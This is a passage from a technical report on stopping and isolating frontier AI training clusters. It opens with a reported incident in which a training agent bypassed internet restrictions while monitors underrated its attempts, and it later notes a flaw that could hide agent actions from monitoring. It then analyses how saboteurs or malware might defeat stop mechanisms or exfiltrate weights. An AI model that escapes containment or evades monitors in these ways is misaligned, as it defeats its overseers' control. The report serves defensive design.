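- 10:05: a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.
- 12:34: staff stopped the run manually.

Detection took 12 minutes, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and OpenAI said this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Under that rule, they would have paused the run at about 10:32.

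Staff who expect software to stop a run may hesitate to stop it themselves. An operator's instructions should therefore name the person who must stop the run by hand if the automatic stop has not worked within, say, five minutes.

Teknofilo reports that the monitors also underrated the severity of some of the agent's attempts because the outside service had returned nothing useful, and that a separate detector did not cover that environment. The consequences seem to have been minor. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but treated it as important because it was the first since the company strengthened its defences after the July attack.

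OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, Business Standard reports. This was its second pause in three months, after a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning in the summer. An 11-day pause would cost about $53 million if it left 100,000 accelerators idle throughout, though OpenAI's actual cost depends on the size of its clusters and what other work they could do.

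Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It described the changes on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and said it would train frontier models without internet access for now.

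Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

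On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop a research job without the job's cooperation. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the procedure. Each job gets an identification number from Control Room and sends it with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks whether the job is still authorised and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. Refusals can begin up to 35 seconds after the stop because the software stores recent permissions to reduce traffic. The job's own code may keep running after that, but it gets no more model output.

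If OpenAI's Control Room fails, the system refuses every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI applied this rule to frontier research first and that the monitoring model can order a stop without waiting for a person.

Control Room makes a stop more reliable, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system decides to stop, and in September that decision was the slow part. OpenAI seems to have since automated it for the clearest cases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese article on safeguards that OpenAI published on 18 November, reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has not disclosed how often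 it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have stopped jobs. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* notes that Control Room cannot prevent a model from attempting something risky.

### Four ways to stop a run that outsiders can only watch

Suppose a safety team outside an isolated cluster receives readings through an outbound data diode but cannot log in. Under the SL5 draft, the team would have to work from an office on the SL5 Network. It could use any of four methods to stop a run.

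| Method | Who or what decides | Time from decision to stop | If the mechanism breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site operator | A person on shift | Under a minute | A colleague can act |
| Automatic threshold | Software inside | Seconds | The run continues, unless the software fails closed |
| Heartbeat | The outside team, by no longer sending a message | About three minutes in the example below | The run pauses |
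| Stop link | The outside team, by sending a message | Seconds | The run continues |

*An on-site operator with standing authority* may stop the run without asking anyone. False alarms should be rare, because she can consider the context and telephone the safety team from outside the Red Zone. But she may hesitate, so she should have orders to stop the run when a top-priority alert arrives and investigate afterwards. She should not report to the team whose run she may have to stop.

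A saboteur on the crew could repeatedly stop the run, but his colleagues would notice. An impostor could phone the operator and talk him into stopping the run, but this would be among the least harmful things he could ask for. A stop on 100,000 accelerators would cost about $133,000 if checking took half an hour and restarting took ten minutes.

*Automatic thresholds* are faster, but monitors check so many transcripts that even a tiny error rate can cause frequent false stops. If they checked a million transcripts a day and wrongly raised a top-priority alert on one in a million, they would cause one false stop a day. At $133,000 each, these would cost about $49 million a year. Stopping only the job concerned would cost much less, around $1,300 per stop for a job on 1,000 accelerators.

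The operator could also require two monitors to agree. But if each independently catches 90% of real cases, both will catch the same case only 81% of the time, so the share missed nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. Thresholds also miss anything their designers left out, such as the environment that OpenAI's detector did not cover. A saboteur could plant text in the training tasks that makes a model appear to misbehave, or quietly raise a threshold so that it never triggers. Two people should therefore have to approve any change to a threshold.

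A *heartbeat* is a regular message whose absence pauses the run. The outside team might send "continue" once a minute over an inbound diode. If the link lost one message in 1,000 at random, pausing after a single missing message would cause about 1.4 false stops a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would reduce that to less than one in a thousand years. A broken transmitter would still stop the run, so the site needs two. Control Room's rule of refusing all requests when the service fails is the closest documented equivalent, but it requires two-way communication because each request needs a reply.

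A heartbeat shows only that the sender is still sending. If a program sends the messages, they will keep arriving while the safety team is asleep or arguing. The team could require one of its members to renew the run's permission to continue every hour, though people tend to approve routine requests out of habit. A saboteur can stop the run by cutting the cable. An attacker who wants the run to continue could record messages and replay them later, so each message needs a number that the receiver accepts only once.

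A *stop link* is a narrow inbound channel that carries only an authenticated stop message. Accidental stops are extremely unlikely, because random noise would have to match a 256-bit authentication code. Without testing, a broken link looks the same as one that is not being used, so the safety team should send a test message every day and check the outgoing readings to confirm that it arrived.

Someone who stole the key could use it to stop the run repeatedly, but for nothing else. Repeated stops would eventually make the crew want to disconnect the link, and an attacker might use them to get it disconnected before doing something worse. If the crew disconnects the link, an operator should watch the run continuously until the safety team has a new key.

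For a run that uses tools, the best foundation seems to be thresholds that pause single jobs and an operator who can halt the whole cluster. A stop link is a sensible backup in case the operator cannot or will not act. A heartbeat suits runs that should never continue without outside supervision, because any communications fault will trigger a stop.

### How the stop link completes a loop

The stop link and the outbound readings together form a two-way connection, like the opposed diodes described earlier, because the safety team can see a reading, send a stop and see the result. Some manufacturers sell this arrangement as a product. Waterfall Security, for example, offers independent inbound and outbound gateways for the remote control of industrial sites. Malicious software inside the cluster could use the same loop to report through the readings and receive instructions through the stop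 messages.

The amount of data the cluster could receive through stop messages depends on the design. A stop message might be 41 bytes long, with one byte for the command, eight for a message number and 32 for the authentication code. If the receiver accepted one message a second and passed all 41 bytes into the cluster without checking the code, an attacker who controlled the sending computer could send in a ten-kilobyte program in about four minutes.

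Three restrictions prevent this. The receiver rejects anything that is not exactly 41 bytes. It recognises only two commands, "test" and "stop", and, after checking the number and the code, it discards them and passes on a simple electrical signal. It accepts one test a day at a fixed time, and after a stop it ignores all further messages until the crew reset it.

On an ordinary day, the link then carries at most one bit, indicating whether the test arrived. Sending the ten-kilobyte program at that rate would take more than two centuries. An attacker could convey about ten more bits by choosing the minute at which to send a stop, but this would halt the run and bring the crew to the console. A heartbeat limits an attacker less, because the sender can omit single messages without causing a pause. It could carry up to one bit a minute, enough to send the same program in about eight weeks.

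These limits hold only if the receiver has no flaw that an attacker could exploit with a malformed message. The receiver is simple enough to be a good candidate for the mathematical proofs that RAND proposes for the protocols in its inference centres.

The outbound link needs limits too. If it sent 200 readings of 16 bits each every ten seconds, or 320 bits per second, stealing a trillion-byte model would take nearly 800 years. An encryption key could still leak in under a second, so the machine that sends the readings must not have access to encryption keys.

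Such connections seem harmless, so operators may easily overlook them. After the July attack, OpenAI reduced the links from its training environments to the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, its own testing agents later found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access in almost all of these services. A diode on the metrics link would block replies but would not stop data from leaving.

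### Restarting after a stop

The earlier rule that one person may stop the cluster but two must approve a restart also suits a misbehaving model, though the restart should also require evidence that the problem is gone. Restarting needs more caution because a mistaken restart gives the model another chance to misbehave, as happened at OpenAI in July, while a mistaken stop only wastes some computing time.

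Before the run restarts, the crew should know how the model exceeded its scope, and someone who didn't make the repair should test the repair. Headquarters should then choose a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, since training may have reinforced it in later ones. If nobody can tell when the behaviour began, it may be safer to abandon the model, as OpenAI did.

During its own pause, OpenAI moved towards a stricter standard for restarts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI models, and calls them an aspiration. Raj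 reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

The requirements for resuming a run should not be so heavy that people avoid stopping it. If every false alarm led to a week of documentation, operators would look for reasons to dismiss alerts. A better rule would let two people on shift resume a run within the hour if they can explain the alert in writing. If they cannot, the run stays paused and the decision passes to headquarters.

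## Opening a temporary two-way connection

Rollbacks, spare parts, telephone advice and automatic stops all work with the boundary closed. If none of them ends an outage, someone will suggest giving the right expert remote access for an hour. The SL5 draft prohibits external network connections, so an operator that allowed this would not meet the standard. Some industrial sites with one-way boundaries allow temporary two-way connections, and they can buy hardware for it.

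### How a timed bypass works

Waterfall Security makes a timed bypass for sites that already use its one-way gateways. The steps below come from the company's own brochure, *Secure Bypass*, and its web pages. Waterfall lists electrical and safety certifications for the bypass module, but no independent security test.

1. *Waiting.* The site has remote-access equipment, such as a server that accepts logins, but the module keeps it electrically disconnected from the outside network. The one-way gateway beside it exports readings as usual.
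2. *Activation.* Someone on site turns a key or presses a button.
3. *Connection.* The module connects the remote-access equipment to the outside network at up to 1 gigabit per second (Gbps). The gateway keeps running.
4. *Session.* An engineer elsewhere logs in, sees the system's responses and sends commands.
5. *Disconnection.* A timer physically breaks the connection after a preset period, typically 30 to 90 minutes according to Waterfall Security Solutions.

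The module controls only whether a connection exists and for how long. The equipment behind it has to check who logs in and what they do. The January 2026 guidance *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with agencies from six other countries, recommends a brokered connection. The outsider logs in to an intermediary in a separate part of the network, which relays the session and allows staff to monitor it. An isolated cluster should also have a crew member watching every command, ready to unplug the cable.

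Waterfall's brochure lists a timer and a signal from the protected network, as well as a key, as ways to activate the bypass module. Waterfall Security's *Secure Remote Access for OT* also offers a serial cable with a software application. IoT ONE's *Secure Bypass*, a product listing that repeats the manufacturer's text, claims that no network attack can activate the module remotely. This is plausible if a key is the only way to switch it on, but if a signal also works, malicious software already inside the network might be able to send it and let an attacker in. A cluster operator should order the module with only the key switch and have a technician confirm that nothing else triggers it.

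### Offshore platforms in a hurricane

The manufacturer's main example of an emergency is a hurricane at an offshore oil or gas platform. According to IoT ONE's listing, the crew must evacuate, and staff on shore then operate the platform through the bypass. The listing names no platform and gives no results. The example also fits poorly with a 90-minute timer, because an evacuation can last for days and nobody is left on board to turn the key again. The last crew would have to set a much longer period before leaving, or the operator would have to activate the module another way, and the connection would then stay open longest when the site is empty.

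Yokogawa, a second manufacturer, describes the same need. Its *Hurricane Evacuation Remote Operation (HERO)* reports that a major oil company has to evacuate its deepwater platforms in the Gulf several times a year, and that long shutdowns often follow and reduce output. The alternative to remote operation is to stop production. Shell's *Offshore preparation during storm season* describes a final crew of 16 or fewer who stay to shut down and secure the platform if the storm keeps approaching.

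Shutting down is usually the better choice for an AI cluster. The crew can save a checkpoint, switch off the accelerators and leave. Three days of downtime would cost about $14.4 million, at the earlier figure of $200,000 an hour for 100,000 GPUs. The weights would stay protected if the building remained secure. A company that cannot accept this loss could run the evacuated site from an office on its SL5 Network, within the enclave's usual limits, without connecting the site to the outside.

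### How much can leave in 90 minutes

The amount of data that can leave the cluster is the connection's speed multiplied by the time it stays open. A 1 Gbps connection open for 90 minutes can carry 5.4 trillion bits, or 675 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so a thief could copy it in 67 minutes. Real connections lose a few per cent of their speed to overhead, but the thief could still copy the whole model within the 90 minutes.

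A hardware cap on outgoing data makes a large difference. The table assumes that the thief uses the full capacity.

| Outbound limit | Data in 90 minutes | Time to copy 500 GB | 90-minute openings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 675 GB | 67 minutes | 1 |
| 10 Mbps | 6.75 GB | 4.6 days | 75 |
| 1 Mbps | 675 MB | 46 days | 741 |
| 250 kbps | 169 MB | 185 days | 2,963 |

If the connection were capped at 1 megabit per second (Mbps), an expert could work at a command prompt and receive several hundred megabytes of logs in one session, while a thief would need more than 60 years of monthly openings to copy the model. Waterfall advertises no such cap, so the operator would have to add one as separate hardware. Shortening the session helps much less, because a 30-minute opening at 1 Gbps still lets out 225 gigabytes, and three of them would be enough to copy the whole model.

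The cap must be based on the smallest useful copy of the model, which may be smaller than the file on disk. An intruder could compress one-byte parameters to four bits before sending them, halving the transfer time. Organisations that follow Thiergart and colleagues' advice to calibrate the enclave's limit to the size of the model should allow for this compression.

A bypass at the outer boundary could also undermine the bandwidth cap around the weights. Suppose that malicious software leaks a model out of a Weight Enclave capped at 250 kilobits per second and stores it on an ordinary server elsewhere on the SL5 Network. This would take about six months at full capacity, or five years if the software used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid notice. An outsider couldn't retrieve the copy while the air gap held, but once somebody opened a 1 Gbps bypass, the software could send it out in just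 over an hour. The bypass therefore needs its own cap, even if the enclave already has one.

### Code that stays after the connection closes

An outbound cap does not stop malicious code from coming in. An inbound cap would only delay it, because malicious programs are tiny compared with models. A ten-megabyte program arrives in less than a tenth of a second at 1 Gbps and in 80 seconds at 1 Mbps.

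Waterfall Security Solutions claims that no remote commands or attack information can enter once the module disconnects. Even if that is true, disconnecting doesn't remove whatever entered beforehand. A program already inside could hide in firmware, collect encryption keys, alter the training code, or gather files to send the next time the connection opens.

Even a short period of live control would let an intruder find out which machines hold the checkpoints and leave behind code written for that particular cluster. Closing the connection on time stops the intruder from sending new commands, but the code may be able to continue the attack without them.

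### Arguments for allowing an opening

The first argument is that availability is also a security objective, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. The US Department of War's *DoW Control Systems/Operational Technology Security Requirements Guide* (2026) lists maintaining availability first among five objectives for the control systems that run military utilities, factories and weapons. A boundary that keeps a system out of action for a week can have the same effect as an attack on its availability.

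Opponents can reply that the guide covers machinery and contrasts it with ordinary information technology, where confidentiality may matter more. A cluster that holds valuable weights is closer to ordinary information technology, because its owner can make up lost time but cannot get stolen weights back. Supporters can still point to clusters that people depend on for urgent work, although those users need a second site more than a bypass.

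Delay can also cause physical damage. The Department of War's guide cites a NASA research facility where a security patch stopped the monitoring equipment on a large engineering oven. The resulting fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. Nobody discovered the fire for 3.5 hours because restarting the computer had also interfered with the alarm.

This case supports monitoring more clearly than remote control. An outsider could have watched the oven's temperature through an outbound diode. But a software change started the trouble, and a hurried change over a temporary connection could cause more. Some damage also happens too quickly for remote help. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) describes cooling equipment for GPU racks that takes three to five minutes to respond under its own control. A crew could hardly get permission for a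 connection in that time, so overheating servers need an automatic local shutdown.

The case for opening a connection is stronger when the damage is slow. If a chiller is failing over several days and only its manufacturer understands the controller, remote access might save the chiller. The operator can prepare for this by keeping the building's cooling controls on a separate network with no path to the cluster, then connect the manufacturer only to that network. An intruder could then damage the cooling system but not reach the weights.

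The argument that staff without an approved connection may make their own, perhaps by running a cable to the office network, is harder to answer. Such a connection would have no timer, recording or cap. Uptime Institute reports that data-centre operators often cross the air gaps around their building controls for reporting, management or maintenance, using removable drives, software interfaces and remote-login portals. Genuine physical air gaps are rare outside high-security settings such as the military.

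Those are mostly ordinary data centres, where making a connection is easy. In a Red Zone, two people would have to work together, without wireless equipment, to find a route through a shielded wall. But the two people on shift may want the outage to end more than anyone, and their managers may agree. An operator without a bypass must therefore assure staff that they won't be penalised for leaving the cluster down, and should search regularly for unapproved cables.

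### A break-even calculation

Suppose a live session with an expert would end an outage 12.5 hours sooner. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, this would save $2.5 million. Suppose also that theft of the model would cost the company $10 billion. The opening pays for itself only if

added chance of theft < saving ÷ cost of theft = $2.5 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.00025.

That is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. All these figures are illustrative, and the result changes in proportion to them. The operator could accept an added chance of 0.25% if theft cost $1 billion, but only 0.0025%, or one in 40,000, if it cost $100 billion.

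The cost of checking the cluster afterwards must also be subtracted from the saving. Keeping the whole cluster idle for ten hours while staff looked for malicious code would cost $2 million and reduce the net saving to $500,000. The acceptable chance of theft would then fall to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Cleaning up would cost much less if the expert were connected to one isolated switch rather than the whole cluster.

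Nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new kind of facility, but the calculation still shows how confident an operator would have to be and how quickly the risk adds up over several openings. Forty openings a year at 0.025% each would add about 1% to the annual chance of theft and about $100 million to the expected annual loss.

### Staged emergencies

The break-even calculation assumes that the outage happens by chance. But an adversary with an insider or a compromised supplier can cause the outage and wait for the operator to open the connection. If the adversary also controls the expert's computer, they can use the connection as soon as it opens.

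The added chance of theft then depends on the share of emergencies that are staged and the chance that theft succeeds in those cases. If theft succeeds in one staged emergency in ten, the operator breaks even only if fewer than one emergency in 400 is staged. That is very hard to establish. A company that investigated 60 emergencies and found none staged could be 95% confident only that the share was below about 5%. To get below one in 400, it would need to investigate about 1,200 emergencies and find none staged, and its investigators would have to recognise every staged one.

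Even 1,200 clean cases would be poor evidence, because adversaries respond to the policy. Past emergencies may all have been genuine because staging one would have achieved nothing while the boundary stayed closed. Suppose the operator estimates the added risk at one in 10,000 and decides to open the connection whenever this would save more than $1 million. An adversary who learns the rule can get the connection opened by causing an outage that an expert could shorten by more than five hours. A larger outage makes opening look more worthwhile, even if an adversary caused it.

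The outages that seem to need a live expert are often those the crew cannot explain, which are also the hardest to distinguish from staged ones. This weakens the reply, open to supporters of a bypass, that the operator should investigate the cause before opening it. An outage is less likely to be staged if the manufacturer can show that the same fault has affected other customers for weeks, although an adversary could still trigger a known bug deliberately.

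The operator can also make the opening harder to predict. Choosing one of three cleared experts at random costs almost nothing and forces the adversary to control more than one computer. Waiting a day would give the crew time to investigate but would cost $4.8 million in the example, nearly twice what the opening would save.

The crew could instead limit what the connection can reach by moving the faulty switch and two spare servers to a bench network that has no path to the cluster, and opening the bypass there. An intruder could compromise the bench equipment but could not read a model. However, some faults occur only under the cluster's full load, and the expert would learn little about those from the bench.

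### Exceptions that become routine

Waterfall Security Solutions recommends one-way screen viewing for vendors and reserves the bypass for trusted insiders, but its brochure also lists scheduled changes, vendor support and internal IT support among the module's uses. A site that bought the module for emergencies such as hurricanes could soon be using it for every software update.

Each opening that ends well makes the next one easier to approve. It also removes a reason to stock the spare part or clear the expert that the site lacked, so the site becomes more dependent on outside help. An operator can limit openings to a fixed number per year, tracked by a mechanical counter that staff cannot reset. That would help, but the managers who set the limit are also under pressure to raise it.

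A boundary that nobody can waive avoids this. An attacker gains nothing by blackmailing the shift leader or posing as the chief executive. Managers also know from the start that they have to pay for staff, spares and tools. A company can always install a cable later, but turning a key takes seconds and can involve very few people, while cutting through a shielded wall, installing equipment and changing the configuration would take days and alert many more.

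If nobody can open the boundary, the company may someday face an emergency in which opening it would have been right. That risk is acceptable for most training clusters because they can stop safely. It is harder to accept for a cluster that runs a service on which lives depend, and the operator of such a cluster should have a second site before relying on this kind of boundary.

### Rules for grids, nuclear plants and industrial sites

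North American electricity companies follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, written by NERC, the continent's grid reliability body. FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them in the United States. The current access standard, CIP-005-7, requires remote users of more important sites with outside network connections to go through an intermediate system with encryption and multi-factor authentication. Companies must also be able to identify and cut off vendors' sessions.

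The standards relax certain rules in a "CIP Exceptional Circumstance". The definition includes natural disasters, civil unrest, risk of injury and actual or imminent equipment failure, if the event affects safety or grid reliability. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Exceptional Circumstances* (2018), a column from one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, lists six areas where the exception applied at the time. They include training before access, visitor escorts and keeping security logs, but not controls on remote access. ReliabilityFirst also excludes situations that result from poor planning or a lack of resources.

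A cluster operator should copy that exclusion but not the whole definition. Equipment fails on a large cluster every day, so a definition that includes "equipment failure" without a strict test of harm would justify opening a connection at almost any time.

The current grid rules still apply because the eleven revised standards that FERC approved in March do not take effect until 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024) states that the revised access standard keeps the additional controls on interactive and vendor remote access. In its order, FERC (2026) treats oversight, consistency and alternative safeguards as fundamental when a company claims that its system cannot meet a requirement. In a separate decision,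 FERC (2026) approved controls to authenticate remote users at lower-impact sites, because an attacker could use many of these sites in a coordinated attack.

US nuclear guidance describes a more isolated design. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, data may flow only outwards from the network levels that contain the most important safety and security systems. Plants can use the guide to meet a regulation, but it is not one itself. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.55(p), lets a plant suspend security measures in an emergency if this is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would provide adequate protection is apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the suspension beforehand, and the plant must restore the measures as soon as conditions permit.

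That regulation does not specifically authorise remote access. A data diode would still carry data in only one direction if a rule were suspended, so the plant would need separate hardware for a two-way connection. The NRC is revising its rules, so operators should check the current wording before using the regulation as a model.

NCSC's guidance for industrial systems is more permissive, but it sets goals, not legal requirements. It recommends "just-in-time access", enabling connections only when someone needs them. Connections should start from inside the protected network, so that the network does not have to accept incoming connections. Emergency accounts must not become a standard method of remote access, and any attempt to use one should trigger the highest level of alarm. NCSC also advises against building a two-way connection from two opposed diodes and relying on software on the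 protected side to process untrusted content.

| Rules | Status in 2026 | Ordinary remote access | Emergency provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP standards for the grid | Mandatory | Allowed with controls | Some other rules relax, but remote-access controls were not on the 2018 list |
| US nuclear regulation and guidance | Regulation mandatory, guide optional | No inward flow to the innermost levels under the guide | A senior operator may suspend security measures to protect the public |
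| NCSC's industrial guidance | Voluntary | On demand, through a broker | Break-glass access with a top-level alarm |
| SL5 draft | Voluntary draft | No outside connection | None |

An expensive outage alone is not a reason to drop the controls on remote access under any of these rules. NCSC suggests writing contracts so that a supplier can switch from remote support to site visits. Its isolation plans also restrict connections during an attack instead of bypassing the controls. The operator disconnects everything except essential flows, which it can protect with data diodes.

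### Connections that attackers used

In January 2003 the Slammer worm entered the corporate network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's line that bypassed the company's firewall. The firewall would have blocked the worm, but nobody had accounted for the extra line. The worm then spread to the plant's own network and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and staff had other instruments.

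Old accounts cause similar problems. In May 2021, criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline through a remote-access account that the company no longer actively used and that required only a password. The attack forced the company to shut down its US fuel pipeline. In March 2019, a former employee of a Kansas water utility logged in about two months after leaving and shut down cleaning and disinfection processes. He later pleaded guilty.

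ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained* describes how electricity companies can miss such accounts. In some cases, a vendor dismissed an employee but did not tell the electricity company for months, so the person's access remained active. These were rule violations, not necessarily attacks. SEQRED's blog post *Secure Remote Access to ICS* blames poorly secured remote access for a recent incident at more than 30 industrial installations, citing an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. SEQRED sells security services, so its diagnosis deserves some caution.

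None of these cases involved a timed hardware bypass, and they don't show how often an attack during a 90-minute opening would succeed. They do support using a timer that disconnects the hardware even if everyone forgets the connection is open. An automatic cut-off would probably have prevented the attacks through old accounts. It might not have stopped Slammer, which infected most vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes.

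### Conditions for opening, closing and inspecting

An operator that decides to install a bypass should set the conditions in advance, and staff should be able to test each one. The numbers below are suggestions. If any opening condition fails, the connection stays closed.

1. *The weights are out of reach.* Staff disconnect the checkpoint storage and remove encryption keys from every machine the expert can reach. They place a harmless test file in the checkpoint storage and try to read it from the exposed equipment. The attempt must fail.
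2. *The cap works.* Staff send a ten-megabyte file through the link to a test computer. At 1 Mbps, it must take at least 80 seconds. The NIST control behind the SL5 draft's cap already requires regular tests of whether data can escape.
3. *Local methods have failed or would take too long.* The shift leader records the result of a rollback, a replacement part and telephone advice, and estimates how long an escorted visit would take.
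4. *The net saving exceeds a fixed amount.* Headquarters deducts the cost of inspection and uses a figure for the added risk that it chose before the outage.
5. *There is no sign of an intrusion.* Someone away from the site checks the independent copy of the logs. An unexplained login or missing entry rules out an opening.
6. *The right people are present.* The required key holders approve the opening, two crew members watch the session, and the expert answers a call to a number in the contract.
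7. *The timer works.* Staff have tested it with a stopwatch in the past 30 days, with the cluster disconnected.

Thirty minutes is a sensible first limit for the session. It should not extend automatically, so any unfinished work needs a new approval. The crew should disconnect early if the recording stops, the expert enters a command that neither watcher can explain, or more data leaves than expected. They should not silence alarms during the session. NCSC notes that staff sometimes disable monitoring rules during maintenance, and warns that attackers can use maintenance to hide their activity.

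After the timer runs out, staff try to send a test message in each direction and confirm that neither arrives. They then unplug the outside cable, put a numbered seal on the socket and revoke the expert's credentials. All of this should take less than ten minutes.

Staff first inspect every machine the expert could have reached, including those she had no reason to use. They compare programs, firmware, accounts and scheduled tasks with a list made before the connection was opened. They also compare the number of bytes sent out over the connection with the number in the session recording. They treat any difference they cannot explain as an intrusion. Even if they find nothing, they reinstall the machines, including the firmware, from older images where possible. No machine returns to the cluster until someone who was not on shift has approved the results.

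ReliabilityFirst recommends a similar order for electricity companies: return to normal operation, look for weakened security, reset any passwords that outsiders received, and only then declare the exceptional circumstance over. The company running the cluster should record when and why it opened the connection, what the expert did and how staff inspected the equipment. It should also record which spare part, tool or cleared specialist would have made the connection unnecessary, and obtain it before opening another for the same fault.
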